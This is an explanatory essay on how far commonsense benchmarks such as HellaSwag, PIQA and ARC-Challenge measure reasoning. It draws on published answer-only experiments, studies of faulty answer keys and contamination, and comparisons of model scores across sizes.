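A model can answer some items correctly using surface statistics as simple as shared words. One HellaSwag item has the label "Roof shingle removal" and begins with a man sitting on a roof. In the right ending, he "starts pulling up roofing on a roof". In the wrong endings, he wraps a pair of skis, rips off "level tiles" or holds a Rubik's cube. A program that only counted the words shared by the context and each ending would get this item right.

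A single word can be an artifact of how a dataset was made. In *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021), Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues found one in Commonsense Explanation, a test that asks why a false statement makes no sense. For "He drinks apple", the right explanation is "Apple can not be drunk". The word "not" was the best single clue to the right answer, presumably because people use it when they explain what is wrong with something. The researchers trained and tested the language model RoBERTa-Large on the explanations alone, and it got 85.4% right, where guessing would get 33.3%.

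Stored knowledge means facts about the world that a model learned from its training text. In PIQA's outdoor pillow item, the choice is between blowing into a tin can and into a trash bag. Anyone who knows that a tin can doesn't inflate can choose correctly, even without seeing the goal.

When the wording of the options doesn't give away the answer, a model has to infer it from the context. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) introduced Balanced COPA, a dataset of mirrored items about causes and effects. In one pair, both items have the options "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt". The cause is bleaching if the stain came out of the shirt, and patching if the shirt no longer has a hole. Each option is right once, so a model that ignores the context and always prefers the same option gets exactly one of the two items right.

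An answer-only test can't fully separate these four. A model can use artifacts and stored knowledge without the context, so both raise the answer-only score. Matching a word in the context, such as "roof", with the same word in an answer requires the context, so the test also removes that shortcut.

### BERT on SWAG and HellaSwag

The best-known result from testing a model on the answers alone comes from SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on several altered versions of SWAG and tested it on items altered in the same way. It scored 86.7% on the full items and 74.8% without the contexts, so it kept about four-fifths of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

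The researchers also scrambled the words within each ending. When the context was present, BERT's score fell by less than 10 points, although it had never seen scrambled text in its original training. When they removed the context as well, BERT still scored 60.4%, with only four sets of scrambled words to choose from, one written by a person and three by a machine. They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly taught BERT to recognise the style of each source.

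Two further experiments support this reading. BERT needed only 64 labelled SWAG items to beat the previous best model, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. Much of its final score therefore depended on training on many examples from that dataset. A BERT trained on SWAG also scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which poses the same kind of question.

HellaSwag's better generator and stronger filter made the items harder for BERT, which scored 46.7% on the validation set after training on HellaSwag with the contexts included. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) trained T5-Large, a later Google model, on HellaSwag's endings without the contexts. It scored 72.1%, about 25 points more than BERT had with the contexts. The filter had removed regularities that BERT could learn but left others that T5 could learn.

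A base model in the harness has no labelled examples to learn such clues from, so its answer-only score could have been close to chance.

### Small models on HellaSwag without the context

Chizhov and colleagues ran this test on ten models. Eight had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Granite 3.1, Pythia, PleIAs and a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The other two were 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, trained to follow instructions. Each model chose the ending with the highest average log-probability per token. It did this first with the full prompt, then without the topic label or context, and then with a few lines of "Lorem ipsum" filler text.

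For each model, the paper gives the share of items it got right both ways, only with the context, and only without it. Llama 3.2 1B got 43% right both ways, another 19% only with the context and 4% only without it. That makes 62% with the context and 47% without. The share of its margin over chance that needs no context is:

(47 − 25) / (62 − 25) = 22 / 37 = 59%

The table gives the same calculation for other models. The published shares are rounded, so the scores can be off by about a point.

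| Model | With context (%) | Without context (%) | Gain (points) | Margin kept without context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46 | 37 | 9 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 | 44 | 15 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 | 15 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66 | 48 | 18 | 56 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 70 | 52 | 18 | 60 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87 | 65 | 22 | 65 |
| OLMo 2 32B, written answers | 86 | 50 | 36 | 41 |

The better models gain more from the context, but they also score higher without it. Llama leads Gemma by three points on HellaSwag with or without the context, so a developer who chose Llama for its score would be relying on a difference that doesn't depend on the context. SmolLM2 leads Llama by about eight points with the context and about five without it.

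The last row shows the same OLMo model under a different procedure, in which the prompt listed all four endings and the model wrote the number of the one it chose. Its score with the context was almost the same as when the program compared probabilities, but its score without the context was 15 points lower. OLMo therefore seems to rely less on the wording of the endings when they appear together in the prompt, or it may just have handled a question with no context badly. Qwen2.5 32B, by contrast, gained 22 points from the context under both procedures.

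An empty prompt is unusual because it puts the ending at the start of a document. Adding filler text before the ending tests whether this affects the score, and for these models it makes little difference. Llama scores about 49% after "Lorem ipsum" and Pythia about 36%, each within two points of its score with no prompt.

Different models also succeed on the same items. Without the context, all ten models got the same 18% of the items right, or about 1,800 items. If their successes had been unrelated, that number would have been about four. All ten got another 25% of the items wrong without the context. A small model needs something from the context to answer those items correctly, though it may be no more than a word the context shares with the answer.

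### What an unchanged answer means

Chizhov and colleagues put most weight on their finding that, on average, about 68% of a model's answers stayed the same when they removed the context. They inferred that for most HellaSwag items, the context adds no information that the model uses.

A model can pick the same ending with and without the context and still be using the context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without the context gives the roofing ending a probability of 0.40 and the other three 0.20 each. With the description of the man on the roof, it gives the roofing ending 0.97. The model picks the same ending both times, but the context has raised its confidence.

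A model that used every context perfectly would answer every item correctly. If it also got 65% right when given only the endings, its answer would be the same with and without the context on exactly 65% of the items. The measured 68% is therefore what one would expect from a model that uses the context almost perfectly, as well as from one that hardly uses it.

The items that a model gets wrong without the context are more informative, because there the context ought to change the answer. The same published shares show what happened to them:

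| Model | Corrected by the context (%) | Same wrong answer (%) | Different wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 22 | 62 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37 | 50 | 13 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 68 | 26 | 6 |
| OLMo 2 32B, written answers | 82 | 10 | 8 |

The small models do look bad here. Even with the context, Pythia still picks the same wrong ending on about three items out of five. Some of these items have faulty answer keys, so no model should correct them all, but the large model corrects about three times as many. The context also makes Llama get 4% of all items wrong when it would have got them right from the endings alone.

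To find out whether a model ignores the question, one has to change it so that a different option becomes right. Balepur and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, using existing items from six datasets, including ARC and PIQA but not HellaSwag. They looked for pairs of questions where the right answer to each meant nearly the same as a wrong answer to the other, then asked both questions with just these two options. For example, "the sun" might answer one question and "the rain" the other. This gave them 820 questions. As in Balanced COPA, a model that looks only at the options can do no better than chance.

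They tested twelve models on the original items and on the paired ones, and the two rankings were almost the same. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Of the 66 pairs of models, only about four swapped places in the first case and three in the second. The top models therefore did not get there mainly by exploiting the options. The rankings don't show how much the wording of the options raised the scores, though, because all twelve models could have gained a similar number of points from it without changing places.

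A model can also learn a shortcut and the task together. Kavumba and colleagues separated out the 449 Commonsense Explanation items that a smaller RoBERTa could not reliably solve from the explanations alone. RoBERTa-Large, trained normally with the statements included, got 98.0% of the easier items and 79.1% of the harder ones right. The shortcut helped, but 79.1% is far above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

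The 15 points that Llama gains from HellaSwag's contexts don't measure its ability to infer what happens next, because some of them may come from matching words such as "roof". Llama may also be making real inferences on some of the 43% of items that it gets right with or without the context.

### Why HellaSwag's wrong endings look improbable

The most likely explanation for the high answer-only scores on HellaSwag is that a weak language model, the first GPT, generated the wrong endings, while people wrote the right ones. The first GPT had about 120 million parameters, and any model that predicts human text better than it did has some chance of telling the two kinds of ending apart.

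A formula from information theory shows why. For text from a given source, the average log-likelihood under a model is:

average log-likelihood = −(entropy of the source + mismatch between source and model)

Entropy measures how varied the source's text is. The mismatch (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the model's probabilities match the source's and grows as they differ more. Training on human text reduces the mismatch with human endings, but it doesn't do the same for the first GPT's endings, because those contain mistakes that people rarely make. As models improve, the right endings should therefore become more probable relative to the distractors, even without a context.

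The formula describes random samples, but HellaSwag's distractors are not random because they had to pass the adversarial filter and the human checks. The first GPT's text may also have been less varied than human writing and therefore easier to predict.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They tested six models from one family, which DeepMind had trained on the same text. They scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, with no solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the models' scores in per cent.

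| Parameters | HellaSwag, with context | HellaSwag, endings only | PIQA, with goal | PIQA, solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 28.0 | 25.8 | 62.6 | 60.2 |
| 117 million | 33.5 | 29.2 | 65.5 | 62.1 |
| 417 million | 44.1 | 35.6 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 56.7 | 43.2 | 74.4 | 68.4 |
| 7.1 billion | 69.5 | 50.4 | 77.4 | 70.0 |
| 280 billion | 79.1 | 57.0 | 80.5 | 73.2 |

Given only the endings, the 44-million-parameter model scores barely above chance on HellaSwag. It is smaller than the first GPT, which generated the wrong endings. The 117-million-parameter model is about the same size as that GPT and scores only slightly better. Above that size, the endings-only score rises with every increase in parameters. We would expect this pattern if a model has to be better than the generator to detect its mistakes.

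*HellaSwag*'s opening example shows how such mistakes help a model. A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. In one wrong ending, she rinses the bucket "off with soap and blow dry the dog's head". In another, she uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy. Both would be strange in any context. The other two endings are the right one, where she gets the dog wet and it runs away again, and a third distractor, where she gets into a bathtub with the dog. Only the context shows that the bathtub ending is wrong. A model that rules out two endings for their wording and then guesses would get half of such items right without reading the context.

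However, absurd endings are not always improbable to a language model. Chizhov and colleagues quote a distractor about improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". This is obviously nonsense to a person, but repeated words are easy for language models to predict, so the repetition could even raise the ending's average log-probability.

Length can't account for much of the effect, because the right ending is the longest in only 23% of the items. A program that always picked the longest ending would score slightly below chance, and Hoffmann and colleagues also found that this rule did about as well as guessing. Length does influence which items Llama 3.2 1B gets right, though. It scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% on the rest.

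Other tests with machine-written options seem to have the same weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests that such shortcuts are becoming more common as language models are used more often to write answer choices. It reports that a model scored 51% on MMMU Pro, a visual test with ten options, without seeing the image or the question.

### PIQA without the goal

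People wrote PIQA's wrong solutions, so a weak generator can't be to blame there. Yet PIQA scores depend even less on the context. In the DeepMind family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 74.4% with the goal and 68.4% without it. As a share of the margin above 50%, that is:

(68.4 − 50) / (74.4 − 50) = 18.4 / 24.4 = 75%

The share is between 73% and 81% for all six models, although the largest has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Most of the improvement with size remains when the models are scored without the goal. Going from 44 million to 1.4 billion parameters adds 11.8 points to the PIQA score and 8.2 points to the score on the solutions alone. On HellaSwag, the same step adds 28.7 points with the context and 17.4 without it.

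Because of results like these, Hoffmann and colleagues argued that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better commonsense reasoning. They recommended that researchers report the gap between the normal score and the answer-only score. The gap is useful and easy to compute, but it understates how much a model uses context if the model is good at guessing from the options. Such a model already gets many items right without the context, so there are fewer items it can improve on with it.

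They also recommended subtracting each option's unconditional log-likelihood, as the harness does for acc_mutual_info. This is a flawed measure of reasoning because it still rewards word-matching, since the context about a roof makes the word "roof" more probable. It also removes the effect of knowledge that applies regardless of the question, such as the fact that tin cans don't inflate.

Chizhov and colleagues also turned their HellaSwag checks into a program called BenCheck. They ran it on several tests, including PIQA and the pronoun test WinoGrande, with Gemma 3 12B, a model several times larger than the eight small ones in their HellaSwag experiment. The scores are in per cent:

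| Test | Chance level | With context | No context | "Lorem ipsum" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 | 52.3 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 | 49.0 |

On PIQA, Gemma keeps 74% of its margin when it gets no goal, almost the same share as the DeepMind models, but only 59% when "Lorem ipsum" replaces the goal. On HellaSwag, it keeps 73% with no context and 50% with "Lorem ipsum". How the context is removed therefore matters a great deal for Gemma, unlike for the small models that the same group tested on HellaSwag. The Latin may have hurt Gemma's performance, or the empty prompt may have helped it. Because answer-only scores depend on the set-up, a statement such as "three-quarters of the PIQA margin needs no goal" is only approximate.

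WinoGrande shows that a commonsense test can avoid this kind of guessing. Its two options are short names or nouns, and neither is more likely to be right without the surrounding sentence. All six DeepMind models scored between 48.5% and 52.4% on it in the answer-only test. They scored about 36% on Social IQa, a test about people's motives and feelings with three options per question, where guessing would get 33.3%. However, small models do poorly on WinoGrande even with the context. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 58.1%, which leaves a narrower range for comparing small models.

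A newer, more carefully edited dataset does not solve the problem by itself. On the hand-corrected English part of Global PIQA, Gemma scored about 85% with the goal and 80% without it. That part has only about 100 items, so the five-point difference is within sampling error.

### ARC-Challenge without the question

The research on ARC-Challenge mostly concerns larger models that saw all the options labelled with letters. Balepur and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and the exam collection MMLU. They gave each model the options without the question, after 20 or 25 solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. The largest margin was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 scored 58.5%.

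ARC-Challenge seems to have fewer artifacts than HellaSwag. T5-Large stayed close to chance when trained on ARC's answer options alone, compared with 72.1% on HellaSwag. The comparison is not quite fair, because ARC-Challenge has fewer than 1,500 questions outside its test set, while HellaSwag has tens of thousands of items to learn from. Still, examiners wrote both the right and the wrong answers in ARC, so they probably differ less in style.

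If the options contain few artifacts, the large models must have had other ways to choose, such as comparing the options with one another. In another experiment, the models saw each option separately and judged whether it was correct. On ARC, they did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were using the relations between the options as well as favouring certain answers.

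A model could also find the right answer by guessing the missing question. The researchers asked LLaMA-2 to write a question for a set of ARC options and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing directly from the options. They examined 43 cases where LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the right option, and in 42% of them its question had the same meaning as the original. In one case, the original asked how logging without replanting might affect people who need boards in the future, and LLaMA-2 had asked what happens when demand for lumber is high and the supply of trees is low. None of the matches was word for word, so plain memorisation of the test is an unlikely explanation.

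Newer models are better at picking the right answer without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models on 1,000 ARC questions with only the options visible. GPT-5 got 55.7% right. They also sorted 180 written explanations from three of the models by strategy. The models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false regardless of the question, looked for patterns among the options or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it picked the right option, but only 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one.

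Some explanations were much less impressive. One item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, explaining that it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and got the item wrong. Written explanations don't necessarily show how a model reached its answer, but the result with the changed item confirms this one.

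Little of this carries over to a small base model in the harness. In the cloze format, the model can't look for the odd one out or work out the question from the full set of options, though it can still use the general plausibility of each answer's text. Ability also matters, since LLaMA-2's choices-only score rose with its size on all three tests, and Phi-2 was much worse than the larger models at reconstructing questions. Many small models also score so close to 25% on ARC-Challenge that hardly any of their score is above chance and could be attributed to either the question or the options.

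### When knowledge needs no question

The outdoor pillow example seems to weaken the case against PIQA. A model that rejects the tin can without knowing the goal may have used the sort of fact that PIQA was built to test, which is that nobody can inflate a tin can for any purpose. If the model has learned this, its answer should count as correct, and the answer-only test is misleading when it makes that answer look suspicious.

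In many PIQA items, the wrong solution is false whatever the goal, because the workers had to write tricks that don't work. For example, the wrong solution in the egg yolk item includes the false claim that pushing a bottle against the yolk creates suction. Seeing the goal therefore raises scores little partly because of how PIQA was designed, and the 75% is not the share of the PIQA margin that models get by cheating.

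The same argument applies to ARC to some extent. Without seeing the question, one model in the 2025 experiments used school science to reject options, such as that spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice. The argument applies much less to HellaSwag, because noticing that an ending is badly written has nothing to do with the event in the context. Some of the wrong endings describe impossible events, so a model may sometimes need knowledge to reject them. But when models see only the endings, the score is close to chance at 44 million parameters and rises steadily with size, which fits a growing ability to detect weak writing at least as well.

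Choosing the right answer to PIQA's pillow question doesn't show that a model has the physical knowledge, since "blow into a trash bag" may simply be the more probable phrase. The smallest DeepMind model, with 44 million parameters, got 60.2% of PIQA right from the solutions alone. It may know a few physical facts, but it can barely tell HellaSwag's right endings from the wrong ones, so familiarity with common phrases is a simpler explanation of its score.

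A mirrored item could help show whether a model uses the goal or just picks the more probable phrase. It would offer the same options, "use a tin can" and "use a trash bag", for two goals: making something soft to lie on, and boiling water over a campfire. A model that merely finds one phrase more probable will choose it both times, so a model that switches from the bag to the can must have used the goal. It could still be relying on how often "boil" and "can" occur together, but testing several goals whose words rarely occur with either object would make that less likely. PIQA includes only the first goal, so a model that simply finds "use a trash bag" more probable also gets the item right.

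## Faulty questions and questions seen in training

A mirrored item is a fair test only if its answer key is right and the model hasn't already read the answer. Neither condition is certain to hold for PIQA, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Some HellaSwag items have two good endings, or a correct ending that is garbled. Much of the material behind all three tests is also on the open web, where developers collect training text.

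### A faulty HellaSwag item

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, picked out a HellaSwag item about lacrosse. In the context, men are playing in a large green field and "people is around the field watching the game". These are the possible endings, two of them shortened:

- the men hold T-shirts, "watching int lacrosse playing"
- the men give interviews on a podium while a gymnast holds a microphone
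- the men "are running side to side of the ield playing lacrosse trying to score"
- the men "are in a field running around playing lacrosse"

The answer key gives the third ending as correct, but the fourth fits just as well and is better written. A language model will assign a tiny probability to the misspelling "ield", which a reader would skip over. Suppose this lowers the third ending's log-likelihood by 7. The ending has about 70 characters, so its score per character, which acc_norm uses, falls by 0.10. If the two endings would otherwise score similarly, that could easily put the fourth ahead.

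A good distractor is wrong because of what it means. In one example from Zellers and colleagues, a wrong ending for a WikiHow passage is that drivers should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. The advice is fluent and on topic, but readers reject it because they know what a red light means.

### How many HellaSwag items have faults

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) estimated how common such faults are by having Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet label all 10,042 validation items. They gave Claude the correct ending according to the answer key, so it didn't have to solve the items. Claude first checked for language errors and nonsense, then judged whether the keyed ending was the best and whether any others were equally good. The 2026 version, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, has new rates and a comparison with human labels on 100 items. The table shows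 the percentage of items with each fault.

| Fault | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors in the context | 39.7 | 30.9 |
| Language errors in the right ending | 6.1 | 24.1 |
| Language errors in the wrong endings | 39.4 | 68.6 |
| Nonsensical or implausible wrong endings | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| More than one correct ending | 21.1 | 8.0 |

In the 2025 version, Claude also disagreed with the key on 3.7% of the items and found no good ending at all in 4.1%.

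Both versions show far more language errors in the wrong endings than in the right ones. But their error rates for right endings differ by a factor of four, so the individual rates are rough. Checking 100 items by hand would also give only rough estimates, since a rate of 8% in a sample of that size has a standard error of almost 3 points.

Actual scores fit the lower estimate of questions with multiple correct endings (8.0%) much better than the higher one (21.1%). If two endings are equally good, even a perfect reader will pick the one in the answer key only half the time. A rate of 21.1% would therefore limit scores to about 89%, and a rate of 8.0% to about 96%. People reached 95.6% on the test set, and Qwen2.5 32B reached 92% on the validation set when it wrote its answers.

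The 2025 figure for contexts is doubtful too. Claude found language errors in 95.7% of the contexts from video captions, compared with 12.9% of those from WikiHow. Video contexts usually stop in the middle of a sentence, and Claude may have counted that as an error despite instructions not to. Chizhov and colleagues attribute these errors to the first GPT, but that model generated only the wrong endings, and people wrote the captions.

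Surge AI had earlier reported a much lower share of faulty items. Its annotators checked 300 random validation items and found faults in 107, or 36%, whereas only 4.9% of the items counted as high quality in the 2025 labels. Surge's sampling error is less than 3 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

Most of the difference probably comes from what each group counted. Surge counted an item as faulty if another ending was at least as good as the one marked correct, or if a reader could rule out a wrong ending without the context. It did not count an item as faulty just because the context had a typo. Claude was also stricter than Surge's annotators. Its label for nonsensical wrong endings closely resembles Surge's second criterion, but Claude applied that label to 84.5% of the items, more than twice Surge's total for both criteria.

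### Which faults raise a score and which lower it

Errors in the wrong endings raise scores by making those endings less probable regardless of the context. Scores fall when the right ending contains errors, the answer key is wrong, or a wrong ending is as good as the right one. Errors in the context affect all four endings, so they mainly make the context less useful.

Faults in the questions probably raise small models' scores more than they lower them, because errors are much more common in the wrong endings than in the right ones. A stronger model gains less from these errors because it would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway, but it still loses points when the answer key is wrong.

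Endings of unequal length can raise or lower a model's score. In half of the items, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% on the other items, for a total of 62%. If it had scored 59% on both, its total would have been only three points lower. A preference for long endings therefore adds at most a few points to Llama's score, and probably loses it points on other items.

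Models seem to do better than guessing on items with no good ending, contrary to what Chizhov and colleagues expected. In their results, the two 32-billion-parameter models scored between 70% and 83% on these items. Even a poor ending written by a person is apparently often easy to tell from three generated ones.

### Errors in PIQA and ARC-Challenge

For PIQA, people's majority vote matched the answer key on 94.9% of the validation items. The remaining 5% or so is a rough upper limit on errors in the key, because some of those disagreements will be human mistakes.

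The instruction-trained Qwen3.5 9B scored 97% on ARC-Challenge in Vollmer's tests, so no more than about 3% of the benchmark's listed answers can be wrong, unless the model had learned wrong answers from a published key. A question that is sound in a school exam can still be unfair in the cloze format, for example if it requires comparing the options.

In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) searched for faulty items more directly. They took 1,000 items from each of four tests, including ARC and HellaSwag, and replaced the wrong options with city names. The right answer should then be obvious, so an item that models still get wrong may have a wrong answer key or an unclear question. People reviewed the suspicious items and still considered nine possibly faulty.

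That very small number isn't an error rate, because the method can't find items with two good answers. It removes the second good answer along with the other distractors. The lacrosse item would probably pass if its other three endings were replaced with cities.

### GoldenSwag and what it leaves out

Chizhov and colleagues used their 2025 labels to select a cleaner part of HellaSwag. The result is PleIAs' *GoldenSwag* (2025). PleIAs is the Paris company they work for. It has 1,525 items, or 15% of the validation set. The filters removed items in this order:

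| Reason for removal | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | 6 | 10,036 |
| Nonsense or language errors in the context | 4,064 | 5,972 |
| Nonsense or language errors in the right ending | 191 | 5,781 |
| Language errors in the wrong endings | 1,975 | 3,806 |
| Wrong key, no good ending or several good endings | 695 | 3,111 |
| Uneven lengths | 510 | 2,601 |
| At least seven of ten models right without the context | 1,076 | 1,525 |

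GoldenSwag drops almost all video items like the ones about the bearded man and the roof. It keeps only 27 of 3,243, less than 1%, compared with 22% of the WikiHow items. The remaining set is much narrower and is nearly all advice from how-to articles. The largest cut also relied on the doubtful label for errors in contexts, so it probably removed many sound items.

Fewer items also mean a larger sampling error. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error rises from 0.5 points on the full validation set to 1.3 points on GoldenSwag, so a gap between two models has to be about 2.6 times as large there to be equally convincing.

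On GoldenSwag, the small models scored lower than on the full set and the large ones scored higher. Removing questions with giveaways or wrong answer keys could explain both changes, but the last filter would have lowered the small models' scores anyway, because eight of the ten models it used were small. Without the context, the small models scored below chance, much as the word-association program did on ARC-Challenge after it was used to select the questions. A new model that wasn't used in the filtering may have an unfair advantage over those eight.

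### New questions instead of corrected ones

*Global PIQA* (2025) is a collection of new items by more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries, not a corrected version of PIQA. One part has 100 items in each of 136 language varieties, mostly written directly in that language. About 60% of these items involve local food, customs or other culturally specific knowledge. Another part has 103 questions with four options each, translated from English into 131 varieties.

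The organisers asked for two solutions that were as similar as possible, with one clearly right and the other clearly wrong. Where there were enough items, they dropped those whose solutions differed in length by more than the equivalent of 25 bytes of English. Native speakers checked every item, usually more than once, but the final check still led to changes in 7.3% of the items. The organisers also dropped six of the 109 questions written for translation because they proved ambiguous. For example, at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for sugar "melting" and sugar "dissolving".

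The harness can run *Global PIQA* in the cloze format, dividing each solution's log-likelihood by its length in bytes. But the English set has only 100 items, too few to compare two similar models. A score of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%. *Global PIQA* is more useful for multilingual models, because evaluators can average their scores over many languages.

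New items have another advantage, at least for a while, which is that older models can't have trained on them.

### Memorising an item and having read its source

WikiHow, Instructables and exam practice sites are on the open web, so a model may have been trained on the source of a test item even if it was never trained on the test itself. How much this raises the model's score depends on how the test's developers used the source.

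HellaSwag is the most exposed of the three benchmarks to overlap with training text. Of its validation items, 6,799 come from WikiHow articles, which contain the right ending almost word for word after the context, but not the wrong endings. A model that has memorized an article's wording will therefore give the right ending extra probability, even if its training text included no part of HellaSwag itself.

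A HellaSwag file contains all four endings and the number of the right one, so training on it makes the wrong endings more familiar too. This doesn't necessarily raise a model's score in the cloze format. A model that answers by number or letter, however, could have memorised the answer key. Chizhov and colleagues therefore shuffled the endings when they had the larger models write their answers.

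PIQA's workers used Instructables pages for ideas, so those pages contain the right solution word for word only if a worker copied it. Many of ARC's questions come from published practice exams, and a web page that gives one of them followed by its answer closely resembles the harness's prompt.

Training a model on a question's source isn't always a problem. A model that learned from an article that wet insoles hold moisture can use that fact elsewhere, but one that only memorised the sentence will do worse when someone rewords the question.

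In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) searched GPT-3's training text for runs of words that also appeared in test items. The search flagged 29% of the PIQA items, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest. The team had collected the training text before PIQA came out, but it included some of the web pages used by the workers who wrote PIQA's questions.

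A model 25 times smaller, with about 7 billion parameters, showed a similar drop, although it had much less capacity to memorise. The team therefore suspected that the flagged items were easier, but they couldn't prove it, so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk. Models with 1 billion parameters should memorise even less from a page they have seen once, though many copies of the same page could offset this.

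Anyone can search a small model's training text for test questions if that text is public. But on HellaSwag, a match with the context alone doesn't show that the training text also included the right ending. A search for exact wording also misses paraphrases.

### Does contamination explain HellaSwag scores?

Chizhov and colleagues argue that contamination is not the main reason why so many answers stay the same without the context, because many of the unchanged answers are wrong. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, gave the same wrong answer with and without the context on 26% of the items, which memorising the right endings would not cause. But memorisation could still account for some of the 43% it got right both times.

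The 2026 version of the study also tested whether a model's answer was more likely to stay the same if the item closely resembled one in HellaSwag's training set, and found no link. This is evidence against the idea that models had learned from HellaSwag's training items, but it doesn't address whether they had been trained on the WikiHow articles.

Models score higher on HellaSwag's WikiHow items than on its video items, at least partly because the WikiHow endings are longer and leave more room for detectable mistakes. Memorizing the WikiHow articles could also raise these scores, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the WikiHow items were also easier for BERT during the original filtering, and BERT's pretraining text was Wikipedia and books.

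Contamination matters most when researchers compare training data. When two model designs are trained on the same text, contamination gives neither an obvious advantage. But if one web collection contains more copies of WikiHow articles than another, a model trained on it may score higher on HellaSwag for that reason alone. Using GoldenSwag would make this problem worse, because 98% of its items come from WikiHow.

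### Seven ways to change a question

A model that has only memorised a question should do worse on a changed version of it. For *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) made seven changed versions of each of 1,600 questions, some from the English HellaSwag and some from a Chinese counterpart they had built. The language model Qwen-Max wrote 24,260 candidates, and human annotators reduced them to 11,200.

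The researchers tested 41 models, including several small ones. For the results below, the harness compared the options' length-corrected log-likelihoods without showing the model the options together. The table gives the percentage scores of three Qwen2.5 base models on the English items.

| Version | What changes | 0.5B | 3B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 50 | 62 | 72 |
| Problem restatement | The context and right ending have new wording | 67 | 78 | 86 |
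| Causal inference | The question asks for the reason behind the event | 52 | 59 | 67 |
| Sentence ordering | The options are possible orders of shuffled sentences | 37 | 35 | 71 |
| Critical testing | No ending fits, and a fifth option says so | 34 | 40 | 43 |
| Reverse conversion | The question gives the ending and asks for the context | 36 | 29 | 30 |
| Scenario refinement | A new context makes a former wrong ending right | 35 | 34 | 34 |
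| Negative transformation | The context ends in "not", and the least plausible ending is right | 7 | 5 | 5 |

In a sample of only 25 original English items and their variants, people scored about 96% on both the originals and the changed versions. Li and colleagues concluded that the models lack a true understanding of commonsense knowledge. The models' low scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because several of the changes don't suit the scoring method.

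The critical-testing items add the option "None of the above four options are suitable", but the model scores each option without the others in its input. The negation items have a grammatical flaw. In the paper's own example, the context ends with "The lady will not" and the right answer is "swings and lands in her arms", which is ungrammatical there. Two of the wrong answers start with "bend" and "adjust", which fit after "will not", and this alone makes them more probable. Qwen2.5 3B got 52% of the English negation items right, instead of 5%, when it was given three solved examples and wrote out its reasoning in English.

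The small Qwen models scored 16 to 18 points higher on the restated items than on the originals, although new wording should have lowered the score of a model that had memorised the originals. The right endings may have been easier to pick out because Qwen-Max had rewritten them in fluent English, while the wrong endings were still the ones the first GPT had written in 2019. In the Chinese set, where language models had written both the right and the wrong endings, the small models' scores changed by no more than about 3 points.

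Reverse conversion gives the opposite pattern. In the English items, the right answer is HellaSwag's original context, often a clumsy video caption, and Qwen-Max wrote the wrong answers. Scores on these items fell from 36% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 29% for the 3-billion-parameter model, while scores on the Chinese items rose from 50% to 57%. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model also gained about 18 points from restatement in English and nothing in Chinese, and did much better on reverse conversion in Chinese than in English. A preference for well-written text would explain all of these results, and would affect small models as well as large ones.

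Scenario refinement is the closest to a mirrored item, because the four endings stay the same and only the context changes. All three Qwen models scored about 35%, so they usually failed to switch to the new answer. But some of these items are faulty too. In the published example, the lady decides not to lift the barbell, and the ending now marked correct is again that she "swings and lands in her arms". A model that chooses "pulls the barbell forward" is marked wrong, even though that ending makes more sense.

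## Whether a high score shows commonsense reasoning

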